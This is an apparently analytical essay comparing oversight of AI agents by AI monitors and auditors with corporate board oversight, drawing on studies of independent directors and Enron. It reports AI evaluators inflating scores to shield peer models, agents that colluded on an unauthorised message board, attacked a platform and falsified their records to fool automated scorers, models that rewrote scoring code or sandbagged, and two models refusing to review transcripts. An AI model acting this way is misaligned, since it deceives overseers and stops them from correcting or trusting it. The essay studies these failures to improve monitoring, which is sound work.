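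Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why this happens. The models may be playing a role or repeating patterns from their training data. They may have learned from safety training not to cause harm and applied that lesson too widely. The study also does not rule out that they actually want to keep other models running.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had earlier shown that the results of such experiments can depend heavily on wording. Models schemed to prevent their own shutdown mostly when the prompt stressed how important their goal was, and almost never otherwise. Song told Kahn that her prompts contained no such language. They did let the evaluator find out what a failing score would lead to, information that a developer could often leave out.

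*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the same models, found that they biased their evaluations in favour of the other agent, especially if they had worked well with it. It confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The rates at which models protected another model, by inflating its scores or in other ways, were within 10 percentage points of the original for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 for Gemini 3 Flash. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged set-up, their results also differed from those they had published.

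The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the evaluators protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This counts against the idea that AI models favour other AIs in particular, and suggests that they are reluctant to get anyone dismissed.

Not every model behaves this way. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on decisions about shutting down either themselves or another model. Some overrode the rules, some refused on principle and some complied fully. A developer could therefore look for a monitor that complies, though the replication's results for Gemini 3 Flash suggest that the test should be repeated from time to time.

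### How lenient monitors compare with captured directors

The closest equivalent to self-attribution bias on a board is a director judging a decision she helped make. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to people's tendency to stick with a failing course of action because they started it. But research on boards gives this comparison little support, since Coles and colleagues found that directors who were on the board when the chief executive was hired were stricter than the others. A chief executive who grades her own results is a closer match, and companies deal with that by having someone else grade them.

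A developer can fix this problem more easily than a board can, because a model in a fresh conversation has no record of having written the code, whereas a director can't forget that she voted for an acquisition. GPT-5's AUROC of 0.99 in fresh conversations was as high as Claude Sonnet 4's on the same patches, so on this task the fresh conversation removed essentially all the harm. The drawback is that the monitor must process the transcript again. Any preference for familiar text would remain, but the evidence suggests that it is small, and a monitor from another model family would reduce it further.

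The inflated scores look more like what Coles and colleagues found on boards with many co-opted directors, where a chief executive's dismissal depended less on performance. Good relations matter in both cases, since the evaluators did more for agents they had worked well with. But a co-opted director is thought to favour the chief executive she joined under, whereas the evaluators also protected agents they had worked badly with, as well as human employees, and nothing suggests they expected anything in return. Replacing a co-opted director with a stranger breaks the tie to the chief executive, but replacing one AI monitor with another may change little, because models from both American and Chinese developers protected their peers.

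Starting a fresh conversation may make a monitor less lenient if the developer leaves out the facts that prompt the leniency, such as the monitor's history with the agent and what a low score would lead to. It does not change what the model learned in training. This is an inference from how the experiments worked. A monitor that can search the company's files may find those facts anyway, as the evaluators did in some versions of the experiment. And if the monitor itself must decide whether to shut the agent down, nobody can hide the consequence from it.

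Adding more monitors will not necessarily help either, because AI judges can share a bias that people do not, and combining judges evens out only their individual quirks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour by AI judges and by people. The AI judges' ratings tended to agree with a model's description of itself in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not.

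Selection is the cause of favouritism that AI monitors and directors share most closely. A model that sends its reports to the least strict monitor gets the same advantage as the companies in *Hiring Cheerleaders* that appointed their admirers. Using a fresh conversation doesn't help, because a monitor that is lenient in general will be lenient there too. Taking the choice of monitor away from the overseen model does help, and developers can do this more easily than shareholders can keep a chief executive out of board nominations.

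The developer still has to choose a monitor, and may pick a lenient one without meaning to. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 out of 1,000 tasks. A strict monitor catches 9 cases and raises 50 false alarms, while a lenient one catches 3 and raises 5. Each false alarm takes up an engineer's time immediately, whereas the 7 cases the lenient monitor misses may not be discovered for months, if ever. A team that compares the monitors by the trouble they cause will keep the lenient one. To avoid this, the developer can plant known cases of misconduct among the agent's tasks, count how many each monitor catches, and leave the choice to people whose deadlines do not depend on the agent.

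## The American rules of 2002 and 2003 that put more outsiders on boards

An overseer who is independent of the party it oversees can still fail because it knows too little. American lawmakers and stock exchanges unintentionally created a large test of this after 2002, when they responded to accounting scandals by requiring companies to have more independent directors. Some companies had to change their boards, while others already complied. Researchers could compare the two groups to study where outsiders helped, where they did harm and how managers responded to them.

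### What the rules required

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Its main requirement for boards was that every member of the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts and auditors, be independent and accept no fee from the company except for serving as a director. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq proposed further rules later that year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, approved them in November 2003. These rules required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The New York exchange also required every member of the committees that set executives' pay and nominate new directors to be independent, while Nasdaq required a majority. Most companies had to comply by the end of October 2004.

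In an early draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) found that about 76% of the companies in their data already had an independent majority in 2000, and 94% had one by 2005. The average share of independent directors rose from 61% to 71%. Nominating committees changed more, from 73% independent to 92%. Work on audits, pay and nominations thus moved to groups with few or no insiders. A chief executive has less influence over a committee she doesn't sit on, but its members also work without the people who know the company best.

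### Why a forced change is a better test

Earlier studies had mostly found that companies with more independent directors performed no better or worse than others. These comparisons have the same weakness as those of co-opted boards, because companies choose their directors. The new rules required companies to add outsiders for a reason unrelated to their recent results.

In the published study, *When are outside directors effective?* (2010), Duchin and colleagues compared companies' performance from 2000 to 2005, before and after the rules. They treated a company as affected if its audit committee in 2000 included anyone who was not independent. In the draft, 36% of companies met this definition, and the share of independent directors on their boards then rose by 11 percentage points more than at other companies.

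The calculation first predicts how much each company's share of independent directors would rise, based on whether the company already complied in 2000. It then relates this predicted rise, instead of the actual one, to the change in the company's performance. If a company that already complied adds three outsiders because its profits have collapsed, the prediction leaves them out, so the calculation doesn't attribute the collapse to them. The method assumes that non-compliance in 2000 affected later performance only through the board. Nobody can prove this, but it is more plausible because compliant and non-compliant companies had similar profits and share returns in 2000.

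### Cheap and costly information

On average, adding independent directors neither helped nor harmed companies. Duchin and colleagues asked whether the effect depended on how hard it is for an outsider to learn about the company. They used three measures, all based on the analysts who forecast companies' earnings: how many analysts follow the company, how much their forecasts differ from one another, and how far the average forecast is from actual earnings. They ranked every company on each measure and averaged the ranks. A supermarket chain with 25 analysts who nearly agree would rank as easy to learn about, while a young drug company with two analysts who disagree widely would rank as hard.

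*The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) reports the published estimates for a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of independent directors, which means replacing one insider with an outsider on a board of ten.

| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies where information was cheapest | Quarter where it was costliest |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3 points higher | 1.7 points lower |
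| Market value relative to the replacement cost of assets | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8 points higher | 2.4 points lower |

The gains and losses roughly cancel out, which may be why earlier studies found no effect. Directors' expertise doesn't seem to explain the pattern. When Duchin and colleagues took account of directors' financial training, academic posts and jobs at other companies, the results held and expertise had no significant effect.

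If companies had chosen their boards purely for performance, those that are hard to understand would have had far fewer outsiders than those that are easy to understand. Tung reports that they had only 2.7% fewer. Some easily understood companies had apparently kept outsiders off the board even though outsiders would have improved results, perhaps because their managers preferred less oversight.

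The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Replacing one director in ten is unlikely to cost a company 15.8% of its value, and the 2007 draft's estimate of the loss was 31% for companies where information was hardest to get. Companies that are hard to understand may also have done badly between 2000 and 2005 for reasons unrelated to their boards, such as the collapse in technology shares. The draft's regressions had no separate term to account for that.

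Tung has two other doubts. Directors can ask for internal documents that analysts never see, so a board may understand a company that analysts find hard to follow. Managers also influence the measures, because analysts rely partly on the guidance managers choose to give. If managers can make a company easier or harder to understand, the difficulty of getting information about it may itself change when outsiders join the board.

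### How companies adapted

Armstrong, Core and Guay (2012), in *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?*, studied 1,892 companies, about 30% of which did not yet have a majority of independent directors. Dealers sell shares for more than they pay for them, partly to protect themselves against trading with people who know more than they do. The researchers used this part of the price gap to measure how much insiders knew that investors did not. It generally shrank at companies that had to add independent directors. Managers there also published earnings forecasts more often and made them more precise. The new directors may have demanded better information, or managers may have offered it to attract good directors.

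Entrenched managers, meaning those who were hard to remove, instead issued fewer and vaguer forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues measured entrenchment in two ways, one of which was the share of independent directors appointed under the current chief executive. That measure is close to co-option, so capture and lack of information may reinforce each other: a chief executive who has many of her own appointees on the board can more easily resist demands for information. However, entrenchment made no significant difference to the measures of transparency other than forecasts.

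Another way to comply was to appoint outsiders who already knew the chief executive. In *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (2019), Wintoki and Xi count a director as friendly if she is legally independent but once overlapped with the chief executive at an organisation such as an employer, a university or a club. Of 2,034 companies in 2003, 424 lacked a majority of independent directors. At those companies, the share of friendly directors rose from about 6% in 2000 to over 12% in 2010, while at the others it stayed near 9%. When Wintoki and Xi compared each affected company with a similar one that already complied, the share rose by about 4 percentage points more at the affected companies. Friendly appointments increased most at small, young companies followed by few analysts, the kind where Duchin and colleagues found that outsiders did harm.

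Wintoki and Xi found no measurable fall in profitability at the affected companies that added friendly directors. They conclude that these appointments were an efficient way to limit the cost of the rules, because a friendly director learns about the company more easily and the chief executive is more willing to confide in her. They think it unlikely that badly run companies were simply evading the law, because the affected companies were not less profitable either before or after the rules. But where oversight was costly, companies with more friendly directors paid their chief executives more in cash and were less likely to dismiss them for poor performance, so friendly directors do seem to have been more lenient.

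Even weak social ties between directors and chief executives can matter. Tung describes a study of Fortune 100 companies by Hwang and Kim, who checked whether each director had attended the same university as the chief executive at about the same time, or shared military service, region of birth, academic discipline or industry. They classed a director as socially dependent if she had at least two of these in common with the chief executive. Chief executives' pay was not significantly different when a majority of the board was legally independent. When a majority was socially independent as well, pay was $3.3 million lower (average pay was $12.8 million). Among companies where every member of the audit committee was legally independent, bonuses were $734,000 higher when at least one member was socially dependent.

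Tung doubts that any rule could list every tie that matters, and suggests relying more on judges to examine particular cases. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, a Delaware judge refused to accept two Stanford professors as independent. The professors were to decide what should happen to a lawsuit against Oracle directors, including another Stanford professor and major donors to the university.

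The US Office of Financial Research, a government body that studies financial risks, published another paper on how companies responded, *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* (Kay and Vojtech, 2015). It describes a sceptical view that the rules would rearrange how companies are governed without improving it. The rise in friendly directors fits that view. Kay and Vojtech looked at four requirements, an independent majority and three independent committees, and treated a company as affected if it had to make at least two changes. They point out that such companies probably had characteristics that led them to choose their old boards, so a simple comparison with other companies can mislead even when the change is forced.

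### Why a stricter board may know less

The studies of friendly directors suggest that a lenient board may receive information that a strict one does not. Adams and Ferreira (2007) modeled this idea in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. They assume that boards both advise and monitor managers, and need the same information for both jobs.

Suppose a chief executive wants to buy a rival company. She knows that the two firms' computer systems will be hard to combine, but the directors don't. If she tells them, they can give her better advice, perhaps because they have been through such a merger. But they can also better judge whether the purchase is good for shareholders or mainly gives her a bigger company to run, and they may block it. A more independent board is more likely to use the information against her. So she tells the board only if she expects its advice to be worth more to her than the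 control she risks losing.

A strict board can therefore block fewer bad decisions than a friendly one. Suppose a strict board blocks 80% of the bad purchases it understands and a friendly board blocks 50%. If the chief executive is open with the friendly board about every bad purchase but with the strict board about only half, the friendly board blocks 50% of them and the strict board blocks 40%. Shareholders who foresee this may prefer the friendly board, even though they would want the strict one if both had the same information.

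The evidence from the American rules supports the theory only in part. Armstrong and colleagues found that companies that had to add independent directors generally became more transparent, which suggests that stricter boards do not always lead managers to hide information. But they measured what investors could learn, for example from published forecasts, while the theory concerns what a chief executive volunteers to the board in private, such as a doubt. The less frequent forecasts of entrenched managers fit the theory better, since a manager needs some power to keep quiet when the board wants answers.

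### When the chief executive can ask an AI model

A chief executive who needs advice no longer has to go to the board for it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025, revised August 2026) builds on the friendly-boards model to study what happens when she can privately consult an AI model. The chief executive in the paper looks for business deals and tries to assess each one. When she can't assess a deal, she may ask the board, which often can, but asking reveals that she couldn't do it herself. A board that is prepared to dismiss her will then do so, because a replacement would on average be more able.

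How strict a board the manager will confide in depends on what she has to gain and lose. In the proportions of Ferreira and Li's diagrams, her bonus for a successful deal is worth 40, keeping her job is worth 48, and the board can solve 60% of the problems she brings to it. Asking for help is then worth 24 to her (60% of 40). If there is a 50% chance that the board is prepared to dismiss her, her average loss from asking is also 24 (50% of 48), so she is only just willing to ask. If the chance were any higher, she would keep quiet and hope to be retained.

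If she also has an AI model that can solve 20% of the problems she can't, keeping quiet is worth 8 to her. Asking the board then gains her only 16, so she will confide in it only if the chance that it is prepared to dismiss her is at most 33%. A chief executive who is less likely to lose her job will also make the same effort for a smaller bonus, so shareholders cut the bonus to about 33, which gives her less reason to seek help. Given both the AI model and the smaller bonus, the best board for shareholders has a 28% chance of being prepared to dismiss her.

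Shareholders lose from this because the board more often keeps a chief executive it should replace. The chief executive gains nothing, since her lower pay exactly offsets her greater job security. In the model she still asks the board, so the harm comes simply from her having the option to ask the AI instead. AI can also make her better at assessing deals herself. That raises the company's value overall, although it also leads shareholders to choose a more lenient board and pay her less.

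The board can also use AI. If AI raises the share of problems the board can solve from 60% to 80%, the same 20 points that the chief executive gained, she has more reason to ask for its advice. Shareholders can then raise the chance of dismissal from 28% to 42%, but the board would have to solve 92% of the problems for them to restore the original 50%. Ferreira and Li find that, in general, AI makes boards stricter only if it improves the board's advice by considerably more than it improves the chief executive's alternatives.

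This argument assumes that the board gives better advice than the AI model. If it does not, the chief executive has no reason to ask the board, and AI models are improving quickly. Nobody has yet tested the theory on real boards. The closest evidence Ferreira and Li cite comes from experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026). When people could get an answer from AI, they largely stopped saying "I don't know", and they gave more answers but were right less often. A chief executive who reacted the same way would ask her board for help less often, even if she did not fear dismissal.

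### Internal audit

A board that can't count on being told what it needs to know can send someone to check. Large companies employ internal auditors, who check whether records are accurate, staff follow procedures and safeguards against fraud and error work. An internal auditor might pick 50 payments to suppliers and check that someone ordered the goods, that they arrived and that the person who approved the payment had the authority. The external auditor comes from a separate firm and mainly gives an opinion on the published accounts. The New York exchange's rules of 2003 required listed companies to have an internal audit function and required the audit committee to meet the internal auditors separately from management. The committee can therefore get information from inside the company without going through the chief executive.

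Internal audit is only partly independent. Internal auditors are employees, and if the finance director sets their budget or decides their promotions, they have reason to go easy on the finance department. Many companies therefore have the head of internal audit report to the audit committee on the substance of the work and to an executive only on administration. Internal audit also works best on things that leave a record. It can find a payment that nobody authorised, but it is less likely to discover that the chief executive privately doubts her own acquisition plan, the kind of information the friendly-boards theory is about.

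Ferreira and Li's model seems at first to suggest that such a source is useless. They consider a board that uses AI and sometimes discovers for itself a problem that the chief executive can't solve. However often the board succeeds, this changes nothing in the model, because shareholders have already chosen a board lenient enough for her to tell it everything, so it only discovers what it would have heard anyway.

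That conclusion depends on shareholders being free to choose a lenient board. If a law imposes a stricter one, as the American rules may have done at some companies, the chief executive withholds information, and whatever the board discovers for itself is new. Ferreira and Li also note that evidence of concealment would help if a contract could penalise concealment, but they rule out such a contract because the problems a chief executive faces are too complex to specify in advance. Internal audit is therefore worth most to a strict board that the chief executive does not confide in.

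Most AI monitors are in that position. They only pass judgment and offer the overseen model no help in return for its openness, so making them friendlier gains little. A reviewer that helps a coding agent correct its errors is an exception, closer to the board in the theory. Relying on a model's own reports is risky in any case, since the models in Golchin and Wetter's experiment seldom reported their own misbehaviour when they were free not to. If a developer also penalises models in training for what they report, they have a reason to report even less, as a chief executive does under a strict board. The developer can avoid this by basing its checks on records that the model does not control. It can collect these far more completely than any internal auditor could.

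## AI auditors reading the records of AI agents

Over several days in July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in the test apart, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI recorded most of what the agents did but, according to Fortune (2026), was not aware of the attack. Outside directors know too little because learning about a company takes time and managers choose what to tell them. OpenAI's difficulty, by contrast, was reading the information it already had.

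A developer can have AI models read the records of AI agents. Researchers often use the term *AI auditor* for an AI monitor that reads such records after the agents have acted.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and some 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had set up without permission. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates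 that the transcripts are as long as roughly 10,000 novels, which would take 27 years to read at one novel a day.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models. These agents, which often managed other agents, picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far too much for three people to check in the time they had. OpenAI supplied the computing free, which would have cost about $400,000 at its prices, and METR took no payment.

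An auditor also needs to know whether any records are missing. For the first two visits, OpenAI had chosen about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in, which could have left out agents that took part in less obvious ways. For the third, it shared 1,196 transcripts that a simple search had linked to the message board. Wijk and colleagues then drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Auditors of company accounts look for missing entries in much the same way, by picking deliveries at random and checking that each appears in the books.

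### What the AI readers got wrong

Wijk and colleagues called their AI readers "often-unreliable". They noticed some of the readers' mistakes and poor judgments only after some time, and they expected that others remained. They tried to check the readers' work by hand, but a message or a line of reasoning was hard to interpret without much of the surrounding text.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Albergotti describes a case in which one AI reader failed to say clearly that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious. A second reader, asked to review the case, was more lenient still. It suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board". The board was the unauthorised message board, so the approval came from the other attackers.

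The cause of this leniency is unclear. GPT-5.6 Sol was reading mostly about another OpenAI model, so it may have favored a model from its own developer. Or any model that reads millions of words written from one agent's point of view may start to share it. Nobody gave the same transcripts to another developer's model for comparison.

The AI readers could also have been lying. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model that had knowingly joined in the conduct they were investigating. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

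Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". In a post archived by The Code, he wrote that the AI readers were about as capable as the agents they studied, but that this didn't make the incident easy to understand. Wijk and colleagues believed that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the readers' errors, but that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. So the realistic alternative to using an unreliable AI auditor was to leave nearly all of the records unread.

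### How much misconduct AI auditors catch

The investigators had no answer key, so they couldn't measure how often their readers were wrong. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) used transcripts that human reviewers had already read and labelled for misconduct. The transcripts came from a subset of MALT, METR's collection of records of advanced models working on its test tasks. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the transcripts as auditors, and Hall and Thompson compared the results with the human labels.

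The study covered two kinds of misconduct. In *reward hacking*, an agent cheats on a task to get a good score. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to write a program to solve a contest problem, but instead changed the scoring code so that its answers always passed. Every auditor flagged this transcript. In *sandbagging*, an agent deliberately performs below its ability, for example to avoid being penalised for having a dangerous skill.

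An auditor can be made more or less suspicious, so its detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. With false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Sandbagging is probably harder to spot because deliberate failure can look like ordinary failure, whereas rewriting the scoring code leaves a clear trace.

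The figure for sandbagging also needs more caution, because cases of it usually come from telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting that instruction from its reasoning. A model that decided on its own to hide an ability might leave different signs. This comparison also treats the human labels as correct, so when an auditor notices something the reviewers missed, that counts as a false alarm.

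Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have changed this, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. A developer that replaces its auditor with a newer model should therefore check that the new model will review transcripts.

### Why most alarms can be false

When misconduct is rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most of an auditor's alarms false, because the rate applies to every innocent transcript. Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts and 1% of them contain misconduct. An auditor that catches 98% of misconduct flags 98 of the 100 bad transcripts, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 innocent ones, which is 495. Only 98 of the 593 alarms are real, so about five in six investigations will find nothing wrong. If only 0.1% of the transcripts contain misconduct,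 about one alarm in 50 is real.

The developer can make the auditor less suspicious. If that cuts the false alarm rate to 1% but also cuts the share of misconduct caught to 80%, 80 of the 179 alarms are real. The reviewers have much less work, but 20 cases of misconduct go unnoticed instead of 2. Hall and Thompson found this trade-off in their results and concluded that the auditors they tested were not good enough where a developer must catch nearly every case.

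They thought the same auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, because the developer can correct for a known error rate. In the first example, the auditor flags 5.93% of all transcripts. If the developer knows from labelled cases that the auditor flags 5% of innocent transcripts and 98% of bad ones, the share of bad transcripts is (5.93 − 5) ÷ (98 − 5), or 1%. The developer can calculate this without investigating any alarms. But when misconduct is rare, the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the auditor actually flags 4% of innocent transcripts, the share of bad transcripts is 2.1%.

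A second auditor can recheck the alarms, but most of its benefit depends on whether it wrongly flags the same transcripts as the first. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first auditor's, rereading the 593 flagged transcripts confirms 96 of the 98 real cases and only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so roughly 80% of the remaining alarms are real. If it instead repeats half of the first auditor's false alarms, about 248 of them remain and only 28% of the remaining alarms are real.

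Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a far larger search. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. It then broadened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, that review would have produced about 460,000 false alarms, so a search of this size needs an auditor with a much lower false-alarm rate or several more rounds of checking.

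A gap in the first search prompted the broader one. An AI agent had helped select the 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across the missing set and found a fourth incident in it. Even a perfect reader of the original 141,000 would have missed that incident. The broader search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

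### Separate records for separate monitors

Auditors share mistakes partly because they usually read the same records. A false entry in an agent's transcript may mislead every auditor that relies on the transcript, even if different companies trained the auditors.

Wijk and colleagues estimated that over 7% of their transcripts contained entries the agents had deliberately falsified. At least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records. The investigators found only falsified entries that were small experiments and easy to spot, but could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

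The agents did not seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, even though it was often explicit about what they were doing. They believed that an automated scorer would check their actions for signs of cheating, and when they gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool that scorer, not a human reader. The investigators therefore learned a great deal from the agents' reasoning. A board that relies on the chief executive's presentation similarly depends on her being frank. An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning might be less frank.

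A developer can reduce this dependence by giving its monitors different evidence. Suppose a coding agent reports that its program passed every test. One monitor can read the agent's transcript, another the log of the machine that ran the tests, and a third the finished program. If the agent falsifies its transcript but can't alter the log, it misleads only the first monitor. Three monitors that all read the transcript would not offer this protection, even if they came from three different developers. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested rules for approving payments. A rule requiring support from monitors that read different records blocked only 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. The two rules were equally safe.

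Internal auditors rely on the same principle when they check a payment against records that different people produced. The method can't settle whether an AI agent failed a task on purpose, just as it can't for an employee, because only the agent's own reasoning and behaviour can indicate that.

### What the developer lets an outsider see

AI auditors also read only what somebody gives them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the period to be examined and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could not question the research model that about 95% of the agents were running, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what the investigators published. It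 had planned a two-day visit, but twice invited them back when their data turned out to be incomplete.

METR has had more varied access at Anthropic, which publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, describes the automated monitoring of the company's internal use of its models and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Anthropic published a redacted version and let METR read the internal one.

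In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section on models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

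Examples that appeared only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader with the same expertise would have been too confident in the monitoring after reading only the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. The public therefore learned of the reviewers' conclusion but had to rely on METR's judgment, because the examples stayed private.

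These reviewers had seen only the report. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how, in October, Anthropic began to give METR researchers the kind of access to its internal systems that employees have. METR then studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competing developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them rested on hidden evidence.

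METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR based this view on extensive private data, so few outsiders could confirm or dispute it.

Cotra (2026), one of the three Hugging Face investigators, objects to settling questions this way. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that nobody can develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. A financial auditor's short opinion is useful because everyone knows which accounting rules the auditor applied. METR's opinions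 have no such rules behind them yet, so readers need the evidence more. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is also reasonable, and is strongest for the evidence that reveals most about how fast its research is moving.

Outsiders depend less on a developer when they can run their own tests. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, from February 2026, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk in any case. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, which Anthropic had released by then. METR had no such alternative for the research model in the Hugging Face case.

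Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. He also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. Hwang and Kim's study of chief executives' pay gives this worry some support, since it found that social ties mattered where legal independence did not. However, METR has published several conclusions that Anthropic can hardly have wanted, which shows more independence than many co-opted boards do.

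His point about authority is harder to answer. A board can demand information from a chief executive and dismiss her if she refuses, while METR can only report that a developer refused. Replacing METR's staff with AI auditors would remove the friendships, and the auditors could read far more records, but the developer would still decide which records they received.

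## Inside the boardrooms of Enron and OpenAI

Enron's directors had authority over its managers, which METR does not have over AI developers, but they hardly used it before the company collapsed in 2001. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, but within five days he had a deal to return.

### What Enron's directors were told

Enron was a Texas energy company that had become a trader of gas and electricity contracts. It was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on December 2, 2001. In *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what the board had known. The subcommittee used over a million pages of subpoenaed documents, interviews with 13 past and present directors, and a public hearing.

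Enron's trading business depended on large lines of credit, so its managers worked hard to show low debt and steady earnings. They did this partly by moving assets into companies that Enron effectively controlled but left out of its accounts. In October 2000, they told the board's finance committee that such companies held $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets, and no director objected.

Enron's directors also received warnings. In February 1999, the company's external auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave the audit committee a one-page sheet that rated several areas of Enron's accounting as high risk. According to a lawyer for one of the Andersen partners present, the auditors described some practices as "pushing the limits" or "at the edge". No director asked for a second opinion or a more cautious approach, and Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. Andersen weakened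 these warnings by recommending no change and approving the accounts every year. Robert Jaedicke, the former accounting professor who chaired the audit committee, testified that when he asked the auditors about the transactions, they usually said they were comfortable with them.

Four months after the first warning, Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, asked to run a private investment fund that would do business with Enron, which would put him on both sides of every deal. The company's code of conduct forbade this, but the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, waived the rule and asked the board to ratify his decision. The directors received the papers by fax three days before a one-hour telephone meeting, which also dealt with a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. They approved the fund, called LJM1, and over the next 16 months they approved two more like it.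 A sales document for the second fund went out to investors the day after the board voted on it, so Fastow had evidently expected the board to approve.

The second fund, LJM2, took part in the Raptors, the deals that did Enron the most damage. Enron owned investments that were losing value and wanted a hedge, a contract under which someone else bears the loss. The other party in each Raptor was a shell company. LJM2 put in $30 million and took out about $40 million within six months, which left the shell with little except claims on Enron's own shares. If an investment lost $100 million, the shell owed Enron that sum but could pay only by drawing on Enron shares, so Enron's shareholders still bore a loss that the accounts did not show. Covering that loss would take 2 million shares at $50 each, or 4 million at $25.

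Enron used the Raptors to keep almost $1 billion of losses out of its reported earnings. The presentation to the finance committee listed a fall in Enron's share price as a risk. The company secretary noted at the meeting that the deal "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility", meaning it would smooth reported profits without making Enron any safer. When Enron ended the Raptors in October 2001, it recorded a $710 million charge and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Investors sold, rating agencies downgraded the company's debt, and Enron filed for bankruptcy within weeks.

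### What managers hid and what directors did not ask

All five directors who testified at the hearing denied any responsibility for the collapse. John Duncan, who had chaired the board's executive committee, said that managers had withheld key financial information. He did not believe more questions from the board would have prevented Enron's fall (CNN Money, 2002). The subcommittee agreed that managers had sometimes misled the directors, but its evidence also shows how much information the directors already had or could have obtained.

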